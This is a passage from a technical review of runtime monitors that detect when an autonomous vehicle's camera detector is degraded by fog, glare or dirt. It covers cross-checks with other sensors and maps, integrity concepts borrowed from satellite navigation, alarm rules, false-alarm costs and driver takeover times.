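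Monitors can raise too many alarms in fog. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog to 2,212 simulated images from aircraft approaching a runway. Their unfamiliarity monitor compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the usual ranges in the training images. Their feature monitor records the ranges of internal features during correct detections and raises an alarm when a new detection's features fall outside those ranges. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the paper's results.

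| Fog | Images with a detector error | Unfamiliarity monitor: alarms on bad / good images | Feature monitor: alarms on bad / good images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |

The unfamiliarity monitor detected heavy fog, but it rejected good and bad images at nearly the same rate, so its alarm was almost useless for telling whether the detector had failed. The feature monitor raised an alarm on bad images about twice as often as on good ones, but it still missed roughly three quarters of the bad images. It checks only features attached to reported boxes, so it has nothing to check when a runway has no box.

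An unfamiliarity alarm can still be useful as a precaution. If nobody has tested a detector in dense fog, it is reasonable for the vehicle to slow down there, even if the detector might work. However, the vehicle will also slow down in every harmless condition missing from the detector's training data.

### Following activations over time

All these monitors judge each frame separately, except the one for ten-frame windows. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a sequence of activations reveals more than a single frame. Their detector used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. For every channel, they recorded the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations. A small network processed these statistics for four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It used only the activations, unlike a check for boxes that suddenly disappear.

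The error label counted a miss only if the road user was up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of error frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Activations, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Activations, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Adding earlier frames helped only a little. Most frames contained no miss, so at a false-alarm rate of 75.9%, only about 18% of alarms would be correct. Confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

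They also trained versions to predict misses in later frames. The version that used three layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. These results don't show that the monitor can warn of a miss before it starts, because a miss in a later frame may have already begun in the current one. A test of early warning would have to count only new misses.

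The same statistics and network could process a camera detector's activations with little extra computation, but how well they would work is uncertain. Lidar detectors often miss objects that return few laser points, whereas a camera loses contrast in fog and detail in the dark. The useful layers may also differ. TRIM did best with early and middle layers, while LFA gave the first camera stage almost no weight. For either sensor, the approach is most likely to help with gradual changes, such as a car disappearing behind another.

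### Fog missing from the training images

A monitor trained on ordinary errors learns which of the detector's activations accompany them, but fog can change both the activations and the causes of a miss. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) identified five ways components inside a detector can cause a miss. How often each occurred differed significantly between standard image collections and robots in use. A monitor that has learned the signs of one kind of miss may not recognise another.

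Even a change of driving dataset can make a monitor unreliable. With the larger backbone, the per-frame mAP monitor from Rahman and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.795 when trained and tested on BDD100K, but only 0.587 when trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI. On KITTI, it still raised an alarm on 81% of the bad frames, but by the same reasoning as for LFA, it must also have raised one on at least 64% of the good frames. When trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.825, so the loss depends on which dataset it was trained on.

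Zimmermann and colleagues tested a monitor on photographs of rain, snow and fog without retraining it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. It converts each set of features to a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when YOLOv8 finds every person in an image and large when it misses someone. The researchers set the alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and used the same threshold for the bad-weather ones.

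On ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of the people overall, but only 15.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor helped much less in bad weather, where YOLOv8 missed 33.9% of people overall and 28.6% in the accepted images. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds substantial computation.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* contains a more direct test with artificial fog. Its monitor uses the internal features of a YOLOv10 person detector to estimate recall, precision and false detections at every confidence threshold. The researchers trained it on 17 kinds of degradation, then repeated the training with one kind left out. The table gives the average error in the predicted precision–recall curve, and its last column gives the error for a baseline that always predicts the average curve of the training conditions.

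| Condition | Monitor trained with it | Monitor trained without it | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| Random noise | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Glass blur | 0.051 | 0.161 | 0.099 |

Leaving fog out of training nearly doubled the monitor's error, but it was still far more accurate than the average curve. The fog was fairly mild, lowering the detector's F1 only from 0.86 to 0.81, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would perform in dense fog. Predicting the curve also did not improve detection. Even the monitor trained with fog set the confidence threshold too low, and the extra false detections outweighed the missed people it recovered.

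Observing the same conditions for longer would correct only part of the error. Across all the degradations, averaging the monitor's predictions over 32 images reduced the error from 0.053 to 0.044, and averaging over every available image left it at about 0.044. The remaining error is a bias that the images share, so a car driving through steady fog could receive the same wrong estimate for minutes.

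The monitor trained without glass blur did worse than the average curve, although its training included three other kinds of blur. Training on similar-looking degradations doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work on a new one. Artificial fog in the training images could help with real fog, as it did for the distance score. Finding out whether it helps a monitor find misses would require a test on real foggy roads with every vehicle and pedestrian labelled.

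## Can other frames, other sensors or a map expose the loss?

A monitor trained on a detector's errors can fail in weather that its training data didn't include. A cross-check instead compares the detector's output with a source that should agree with it, such as the previous frame, a second camera, a radar or a map. It requires no examples of fog, but it works only if the other source still contains what the camera has lost.

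### Objects that vanish between frames

Suppose a detector reports a cyclist 30 m ahead in five consecutive frames and nothing in the sixth. At ten frames a second, the cyclist has had no time to leave the road, so the detector has probably missed them. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example of a formal rule for such cases. If an object's probability of being a cyclist is above 0.7, it must stay above 0.6 for the next five frames.

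*Failing to Learn* finds possible misses by looking for objects that disappear from the detector's output. A tracker follows the image patch around each detected object, even after the detector stops reporting it. If no current detection box overlaps the patch by at least half, the object becomes a candidate miss. Because the tracker can also be wrong, a classifier then checks each candidate.

On KITTI, treating every candidate as a miss gave an average precision of 0.65 to 0.87, depending on the detector. The classifier raised this to 0.87–0.94, although it was trained only on simulated driving. These scores exclude objects that the detector has never reported, because an object becomes a candidate only when it vanishes from the detector's output. The paper's example is a car pulling out of a driveway, which the detector might first report ten frames later, after a collision. A broken-down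 car in fog poses the same problem.

Misses also tend to last. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses a certain car in 20% of frames. The probability of missing it in five consecutive frames would be 0.03% if the misses were independent, but 13% if each miss had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame.

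A detector can be consistent from frame to frame and still be wrong. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measures consistency by counting objects that the detector finds in only one of two adjacent frames. If the same two cars appear in both frames and the detector finds both in the first but only one in the second, the score is (2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. Missing both cars in both frames would not lower the score.

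### Two cameras that disagree

Two cameras with overlapping views should report the same objects at slightly different positions. For parallel cameras, the horizontal shift in pixels is f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the distance to the object. If f is 700 and B is 0.5 m, a car at 25 m shifts by 14 pixels. If the right camera's detector reports the car at column 600, the left camera's detector should report it at about column 614. If the left detector reports nothing there, one of the two detectors is probably wrong.

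*Failing to Learn* also tested this check. With the most accurate of its three detectors on KITTI, the check between frames flagged 1,335 misses and the check between cameras flagged 1,509, but only 493 were the same, so running both finds many more misses than running either alone. The check between cameras works poorly for small objects, because errors in the estimated shift are large compared with their size, and for objects hidden from one camera.

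This check should expose faults such as a drop of water on one lens. Fog is much harder to detect, because two cameras side by side look through the same air, so both detectors may miss the same car. The paper's tests on unlabelled recordings covered only sunny and overcast weather.

### Comparing the image with an earlier one

A monitor can also compare the images themselves, which works even if the detector has never reported an object. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) divides each frame into blocks and compares them with the last clear frame from the same camera. The check needs no training. It flags a block for glare if more than half of its pixels are saturated and fewer than a fifth were before. It flags a block for lost detail if the average change in brightness between neighbouring pixels has fallen below 35% of its earlier value. Blocks that had little detail to begin with,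 such as sky, don't count.

The researchers added artificial degradation to real driving images and measured how much of the altered area the check flagged.

| Degradation | Share of altered area flagged |
|---|---|
| Dirt or water on the lens | 82% |
| Overexposure at a tunnel exit | 79% |
| Fog | 68% |
| Severe glare | 47% |
| Moderate glare | 19% |
| Rain | 0% |

The glare figures are low partly because a faint veil alters almost the whole image, while the check flags places where detail has disappeared. The artificial rain left enough fine detail in each block to pass the check. The check also wrongly flagged more than 2% of the image on 60% of clean frames, mostly where the scene had changed since the earlier frame. A monitor that raised an alarm at any flagged block would do so almost constantly.

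The fog result depends on having a clear frame from about two seconds earlier, as if the car had just entered a fog bank. Noise aside, the check flags a block once fog leaves less than 35% of its contrast. With an optical range of 100 m, it flags every block whose contents are more than about 35 m away.

Gradual fog is harder to detect by comparing frames. Suppose the optical range falls steadily from 200 m to 100 m over a minute. In two seconds, β rises by only 0.0005 per metre and the contrast of a car at 50 m falls by 2.5%, so no block comes close to the limit. If each frame that passes becomes the new reference, as Guo and Song propose for use on the road, the comparison never reveals the fog.

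They also measured how degradation affects driving models that plan a path directly from camera images. They counted a scene as a collision if the planned path overlapped the recorded position of a road user. The table gives the results for a model called AutoVLA in 688 scenes, each with a road user in the vehicle's path.

| Images | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Artificial rain | 16.6% |
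| Artificial fog | 20.2% |
| Lens dirt hiding the road user | 20.9% |
| The same dirt elsewhere in the image | 16.9% |

The rain result is well within chance (p = 0.79), but rain did affect the plans. It caused collisions in 30 scenes and removed them in 27, while repeating the clean test changed the outcome in only five. In real recordings, AutoVLA had collisions in 35.5% of 186 rain scenes, compared with 15.7% of daytime scenes. A second model, Qwen-Drive, had collisions in 1.1% of rain scenes and 3.5% of daytime scenes. The rain and daytime scenes were different, so neither comparison isolates the effect of rain. These results don't justify treating rain as harmless just because the check doesn't flag it.

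The fog result is also uncertain. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 percentage points in the main test, but in a separate set of 599 scenes, neither model got significantly worse in fog. The result for hidden road users is clearer. In 92% of the scenes where dirt caused a new collision, AutoVLA planned to travel further than it had with the clean image, by 5.4 m on average across those scenes.

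Earlier frames can briefly protect a planner when the latest frame is degraded. AutoVLA uses four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Severe glare over the road user in all four frames raised the collision rate to 20.9%, but glare in only the latest frame left it at 16.6%.

### Radar and lidar returns without a camera object

Radar works like lidar but uses radio waves. If the radar reports a stationary object 60 m ahead in the lane and the camera's detector reports nothing, the detector may have missed a car, or the radar may be wrong. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that radar signals bouncing between reflective surfaces can create "ghost" objects.

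Antonante and colleagues tested such comparisons in a simulator, using Baidu's open-source driving software. In one scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). The radar detected the deer, but the camera's detector did not. Their monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, including fog and rain, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

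That lead time depends on the low speed. At a constant 8.4 m/s, the first alarm came about 61 m from the deer. A car travelling at 110 km/h with the same braking would need 78 m to stop, even if braking began immediately.

The alarm also stopped for a few metres during the approach. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their outputs did not conflict. The researchers suggest that the monitor could keep the object in memory, because a deer that leaves the radar's view is probably still there.

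Fog can cause the same failure by weakening the camera and the lidar at the same time. Zhang and colleagues rated the effect of weather on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or complete failure). A rating of 4 means errors 30% to 50% of the time.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, over 25 mm per hour | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog, visibility below 500 m | 4 | 4 | 0 |
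| Dense mist or smoke, visibility below 100 m | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The 2021 ratings are rough, but they show why the choice of second sensor matters. Lidar provides its own light, so it is a good check in darkness and low sun. But in a fog chamber with a visibility of 17 m, lidar detected a person no more than 13 m away, and with too few points to recognise them easily. At a visibility of 162 m, the detection range rose to 47 m. Fog affects radar much less, but radar's low resolution makes it poor at detecting pedestrians and judging an object's shape.

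### Signs and lane markings on a map

A detailed map lists objects that the camera should find. Suppose a detector normally reports one type of road sign from 80 m away. On a wet road, the car passes three mapped signs of this type, and the detector reports them only at 35, 32 and 38 m. At 48 km/h, the stopping distance on that road is 51 m, so the car is going too fast to stop within the distance at which the detector is finding signs. Between signs, the distance to the furthest lane marking that the camera system finds can provide a similar measurement.

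One missing sign is weak evidence of a degraded camera, because a lorry may be hiding the sign, workers may have removed it, or the car may be wrong about its own position. Antonante and colleagues cite a method by Lambert and Hays that compares a map with sensor data to find changes the map doesn't yet include. A mismatch can therefore mean that the map is outdated or that the camera is degraded. Several missing signs in a row are stronger evidence of a degraded camera if lidar or satellite positioning confirms the car's location.

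Signs may also be too far apart. At 110 km/h, signs spaced 500 m apart provide a measurement every 16 seconds, but a car can enter a fog bank in two seconds. Reflective signs are also much easier to detect in headlights than pedestrians in dark clothes, so finding every sign doesn't prove that the detector would find a pedestrian. A map can't list pedestrians or broken-down cars.

A map can record where a detector tends to fail. *Failing to Learn* plotted a detector's suspected misses by location and found that the error rate at several junctions in Oxford was about twice that at similar junctions nearby. A car could slow down at such places before any check raises an alarm.

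### Naming the faulty part

Vehicles with several sensors usually merge their data, which is called sensor fusion. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can hide the degradation of one sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty. A car might then continue into thicker fog relying almost entirely on its radar.

Comparing the sensors in pairs before merging their data can narrow down the fault. In this made-up example, the pedestrian is within range of all three sensors.

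| Comparison | Only the camera misses the pedestrian | The camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | disagree | disagree |
| Camera and lidar | disagree | agree |
| Lidar and radar | agree | disagree |

The simplest method from Antonante and colleagues finds the smallest set of faults that explains every disagreement. If fᵢ is 1 for a faulty part and 0 for a sound one, the method minimises Σfᵢ while requiring that each failed comparison include at least one faulty part. When only the camera misses the pedestrian, the method correctly identifies the camera as faulty. But when fog hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, it identifies the radar as faulty, even though the radar is the only sensor that is right.

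A second method uses probabilities. Each comparison has a chance p of revealing a fault in either sensor and a chance q of a false alarm for each sound sensor. The probability that the two sensors agree is then

P(agree) = (1 − p)^k · (1 − q)^(2 − k)

where k is the number of faulty sensors in the pair. With a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.05, this is 90% for two sound sensors, 9.5% for one faulty sensor and 1% for two. The formula therefore makes agreement least likely when both sensors are faulty. If fog hides the same pedestrian from both, they will almost certainly agree. The framework allows other formulas, and a monitor for fog would need one that includes shared misses.

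The researchers compared the camera, lidar, radar and merged outputs, running 18 comparisons every 0.3 seconds to check for missing objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. The probabilistic method judged 93.3% of the possible faults correctly. Its precision was 85% and its recall 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults.

A much simpler rule was nearly as accurate, at 92.4%. It ranks the sources by reliability (radar, merged output, lidar, camera) and treats the lower-ranked one as wrong whenever two disagree. In the fog example, this rule would correctly identify both the camera and the lidar as wrong.

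The simple rule correctly determined whether anything was wrong 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes classified a real disagreement as a false alarm. A degradation monitor could therefore raise an alarm after any disagreement and use the probabilistic method to identify the cause.

The number of faults a system can be sure of identifying depends on how reliable its comparisons are. For this set of 18, the system is guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults if comparisons always reveal a fault. That falls to three if a comparison can pass when everything it compares has failed, as can happen in fog. If a comparison can pass whenever there is any fault, there is no guarantee.

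Changes over time and the robot's movement can also help diagnose faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) concluded that checking consistency over time could make faults easier to identify, but adding a second time step to the 18 comparisons raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception system would report under each possible fault and uses the robot's control inputs to tell the faults apart. For example, a small steering movement shifts the scene in the image, but a smear on the lens stays in the same place.

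Many disagreements, such as one caused by missing a parked car on the far side of a divided road, don't affect the vehicle's plan. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore proposes an alarm only when the failure puts the planned path at significant risk. This would reduce needless braking, but the monitor still needs some evidence of the missing object.

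### The argument over a second kind of sensor

Some argue that only an independent sensor can reveal that a camera is blind. Zhang and colleagues write that a "camera alone definitely cannot beat the weather", citing a simulation in which a camera's miss rate rose by up to 40% at night or in fog. The deer test supports this view because only the radar gave any sign of the animal.

Tesla, whose camera-based system is the subject of the US investigation, takes the opposite view. It argues that conflicting sensors add risk and that better use of raw camera data removes the problem. The first claim has some support. A false radar detection can make a car brake unnecessarily, and combining data from two sensors can make detection worse. When Wan and colleagues combined colour and thermal cameras, average precision rose from 49.9% to 53.3% at night but fell from 63.0% to 59.9% by day. Average pedestrian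 recall rose from 37.8% to 45.3% at night and from 46.4% to 50.4% by day.

Raw data could help in fog too. In the earlier example, a car and a wall 100 m away differed by only 3 levels out of 255. A raw image with 12 bits per pixel has 16 times as many levels, so the difference could be about 48 levels. A detector could then find the car from further away, provided the difference exceeded the sensor's noise. But raw data contain nothing about a pedestrian behind mud or in a saturated part of the image. The vehicle carrying the camera would also still need a way to detect when the camera has reached its new limit.

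Conflict between sensors matters less for a monitor than for a driving system, which has to decide which sensor to follow. A monitor can slow the car because two sensors disagree, without determining which is right, though this leads to false alarms.

A single camera can reveal fog through fading lane markings or missing mapped signs, so an independent sensor is not always necessary. But finding an unmapped object that has never been visible to any camera requires a sensor that still works in those conditions, which in fog means radar rather than lidar. Whether adding radar makes a car safer overall also depends on how often its false detections cause needless braking. Testing this would require driving the same foggy roads with and without the radar and counting both missed and false alarms.

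## When may a system count its camera as available?

A vehicle should act on its camera's output only if it has evidence that the camera is adequate. A system without a monitor gives no alarm in either clear air or fog, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence. If the system has a monitor, the absence of an alarm is evidence only if the monitor would probably have raised one in a degraded state.

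Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Let π be the share of driving time in which the camera is degraded, m the missed-alarm rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the monitor is silent, the probability that the camera is degraded is

P(degraded | silence) = m·π / (m·π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

Suppose the camera is degraded 2% of the time, and the monitor misses 10% of degraded periods and raises false alarms in 1% of normal ones. When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that the camera is degraded is 0.002/0.972, or about 0.2%, a tenth of what it would be without the monitor. The table compares this result with those for other monitors.

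| Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms | Probability of degradation after silence | Probability of degradation after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | no alarms |
| Good monitor | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 65% |
| Monitor that fails in the same images as the detector | 50% | 1% | 1.0% | 51% |
| Monitor with many false alarms | 10% | 64% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

The last row uses a real false-alarm rate. When set to catch 90% of the frames with a miss, the lidar monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues also raised alarms on 64% of the good frames. At that rate, an alarm is hardly worth acting on. The absence of an alarm is also weaker evidence of a good frame than with the good monitor, although both monitors catch 90% of the frames with a miss.

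The 2% is an average over all driving. On a foggy morning the camera might be degraded 30% of the time, and it would then have a 4% chance of being degraded even when the good monitor raises no alarm. The chance of undetected degradation is therefore higher in bad weather, even if the monitor works just as well there.

### Monitors that fail with the detector

A monitor with a low missed-alarm rate can still miss many of the images in which the detector fails. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of degraded images and the monitor fails to raise an alarm in 10%. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide in 2% of degraded images. If every missed alarm occurs in an image with a missed pedestrian, they coincide in 10%, and the monitor misses half of the dangerous images even though its overall missed-alarm rate is still 10%.

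The monitor and the detector are likely to fail together if they share a camera, network layers or training images. *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's online reference on satellite navigation, describes a common practice of making the checking mechanism completely independent of the rest of the system. A monitor that reads the camera image can't be completely independent of the camera, but its features and training data can differ from the detector's.

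Independence can also disappear after an update. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned driving controller and a separate monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. In a made-up example, the controller makes 100 dangerous errors before the update and the monitor catches 95, leaving 5. After the update, the controller makes only 40, but they are harder to recognise and the monitor catches 30, leaving 10.

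Improving a detector can also reduce the total number of failures its monitor misses, even if the monitor misses a larger share of those that remain. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place objects on a tray while a fixed vision-language model judged whether it had succeeded. As the robot's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, the share of attempts leaving the object hovering that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. But these attempts became so rare that the wrongly accepted ones fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the detector and monitor fail together after any detector update, because neither one's error rate alone determines this.

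### Integrity in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver can report a precise position that is wrong, much as a detector can report a confident list with a pedestrian missing. Aviation therefore doesn't count a position as usable just because the receiver produces one. It uses four requirements, which Navipedia defines in *Integrity*, *Continuity* (2011) and *GNSS Performances* (2011):

- Integrity is the trust that users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it.
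- Availability is the share of time in which the system is usable for the intended purpose.
- Continuity is the probability that the system keeps working throughout an operation, given that it was available at the start.
- Time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the alarm.

Integrity requirements are much stricter than accuracy requirements. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy as a limit that 95% of errors must stay within, but for integrity the percentage is between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. Little can be inferred about errors this rare from a small average error.

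A satellite navigation receiver can't measure its own error directly, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. It compares this bound with the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the alert limit is 40 m, the system is available at a protection level of 25 m but unavailable at 50 m, even if the true error is only 5 m. The dangerous case is a protection level of 25 m with a true error of 60 m, which Navipedia calls hazardously misleading information. The equivalent in a camera monitor is a missed alarm.

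Time to alert is the maximum delay allowed between a failure and its alarm, whereas lead time requires a warning before perception fails. With a time to alert of two seconds, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) can travel 60 m after its camera fails before the alarm comes.

Continuity matters because the same availability can feel very different to a driver, depending on how often the camera is interrupted. A camera is available 99% of the time whether it has one 36-second interruption per hour or 36 one-second interruptions. A system that hands over at every alarm would do so once an hour with the first pattern and 36 times with the second.

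### From satellites to cameras

*Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* noted in 2024 that integrity monitoring was well established for satellite navigation but had received little attention for visual navigation. The most direct transfer of the satellite methods so far is to aircraft that use a camera to find their position relative to a runway.

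*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks whether redundant measurements agree. A neural network marks known points on the runway, such as its four corners, and estimates the uncertainty of each. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the points. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two redundant values for the agreement check.

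If random noise is the only error in the corners, r², the sum of the squared, scaled mismatches, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that noise alone pushes r² above a threshold T is exp(−T/2). For a 1% false-alarm rate, T is 9.2.

This threshold depends on accurate uncertainty estimates from the network. If the network estimates half the true uncertainty, r² becomes four times too large and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 32%. According to the paper, such excessive alerts could make the system unusable. If the network estimates twice the true uncertainty, false alarms almost disappear, but so do many correct alarms.

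*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) added the protection level, which covers faults that the check doesn't detect. Some faults leave no mismatch because the wrong corners perfectly fit a different aircraft position. If such faults could be of any kind and size, the protection level would be infinite. RAIM therefore uses a list of specific faults and their probabilities, and reserves part of the permitted risk for fault combinations it doesn't check.

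The runway check works because a runway has four corners, so the software knows how many points to expect. A road can have any number of pedestrians, so missing one leaves no mismatch to detect. Fog also affects every object at once, while a typical RAIM fault affects one or a few measurements. The mathematics of the runway check doesn't solve the problem of misses, but its decision rule still applies to road detectors. The system has to show that it is within limits before anything relies on it.

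*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on locating vehicles in road tunnels with cameras, satellite signals and acoustic sensing, uses a rule with three states. The system is nominal if its error bound is within the alert limit and all checks pass. It is degraded if the bound is too large or the sensors can observe too little, and it goes to fallback if the bound is invalid. For a camera, fallback would apply if a visibility estimator stopped producing estimates in dense fog.

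The paper also states that any claim of integrity needs evidence on how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports a safe state, and how long alerts take. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) calls the justification for such a bound its credibility. A bound derived only from artificial fog would have little credibility on a real foggy road, even if its stated risk were very small.

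### Raising and clearing an alarm

A monitor usually scores each frame, and designers have to decide when a score should trigger an alarm. Acting on single frames produces too many false alarms, even if the monitor wrongly flags only 3% of good frames.

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If a monitor wrongly flags 3% of frames and the errors are independent, requiring five flags in a row at ten frames a second reduces false alarms to about one in 1,200 hours. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to repeat. If each wrong flag has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the same rule gives about 71 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore have to measure the rule's effect on continuous recordings, because they can't calculate it from the error rate on single images.

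Requiring more consecutive flagged frames before an alarm reduces false alarms but delays correct ones, a trade-off that *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines*, a 2025 paper, describes for an industrial alarm. If a camera runs at ten frames a second and the alarm requires five consecutive flagged frames, a monitor that flags each degraded frame independently with 90% probability takes an average of seven frames, or 0.7 seconds, to raise the alarm. At 50% probability, the average is 62 frames, or 6.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 186 m.

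A less strict rule counts flagged frames in a sliding window, so one unflagged frame doesn't restart the wait. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) raises its alarm after a set number of flagged frames within about 0.4 seconds and clears it only when the count falls to a lower number.

Using separate levels to raise and clear an alarm, known as hysteresis, also keeps it from switching on and off around a single threshold. Suppose a camera health score in patchy fog reads 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.63. With one threshold at 0.60, the driver gets two alarms. If the alarm starts below 0.60 and clears only above 0.70, the driver gets one alarm that stays on. However, the vehicle remains restricted for a while after the camera has recovered.

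A monitor that compares each frame with a clean reference needs a rule for which frames may enter the reference. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes such a monitor for surveillance cameras. It gives one alarm per episode, requires a clean frame to end the episode and never adds a flagged frame to the reference, so it can't come to treat a covered lens as normal. It could still come to treat slowly thickening fog as normal, as in the frame comparison by Guo and Song, unless it used a fixed reference, such as one recorded on a clear day.

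Their design also shows how a filter against false alarms can disable a monitor. One of its alarms responds to jumps in brightness of more than 80 levels, and an optional filter ignores very rapid changes, such as a light being switched on. If the filter's limit is 80 or lower, every jump large enough to set off the alarm also triggers the filter, which suppresses the alarm on that frame. The monitor would appear to have no false alarms, but the absence of this alarm would not be evidence that the camera was working.

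The monitor raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours of recordings known to contain no tampering. The true rate could be as high as about one every three hours, by the usual statistical rule for zero events, which would mean two or three a week for someone who drives an hour a day.

### The cost of false alarms

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates a monitor's safety gain from the hazard that remains and from the availability it costs. A monitor can improve safety and still cost too much availability to be worth using. The limit depends on how common degradation is and on the harm each alarm prevents or causes. If a correct alarm prevents k times as much harm as a false one causes, the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

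f* = k·(1 − m)·π / (1 − π)

If a monitor misses 10% of alarms, degradation occurs 2% of the time and k is 10, the limit on false alarms is 18%. If degradation occurs only 0.1% of the time, the limit drops to 0.9%. A monitor in a dry region may therefore have to produce far fewer false alarms than the same monitor on a foggy coast.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculated break-even rates for monitors of robot-control models from the measured failure rates and alarm times. In one test, the monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but to break even it could raise false alarms on at most 1.01% of successful runs, and it raised them on 7.25%. In another, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The limits were low partly because correct alarms came late. In the first test, they came at step 133 on average and false ones at step 62, so a correct alarm saved little of a failing run, while a false one interrupted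 a good run early. The harms in these tests were lost time and unfinished tasks. In a car, a higher false-alarm rate can be acceptable if each correct alarm may prevent a collision, but not if drivers stop responding to alarms.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites evidence that drivers may mistake an early request to resume control for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. A longer lead time therefore isn't always better. Including the cause in the warning, such as fog ahead, might help when the driver still sees a clear road.

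### How long drivers take

A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 120 m during a four-second handover. Whether four seconds is enough depends on the driver and the situation. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 publications, mainly on vehicles that let the driver look away until the system issues a takeover request. They define takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

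One review cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Individual study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers, the average was 1.14 seconds. According to the review, results from real cars and simulators can differ substantially, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that much of the research uses simulators.

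Designing for the mean response time would leave many drivers too little time, because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Response time also depends on traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

A driver who has just moved the wheel or pedal may not yet have the situation under control. Researchers often allow seven seconds between the takeover request and the automation's limit, but some studies in the review found this too short. Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that these budgets average 6.00 seconds longer than a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 260 m in the total of 8.65 seconds.

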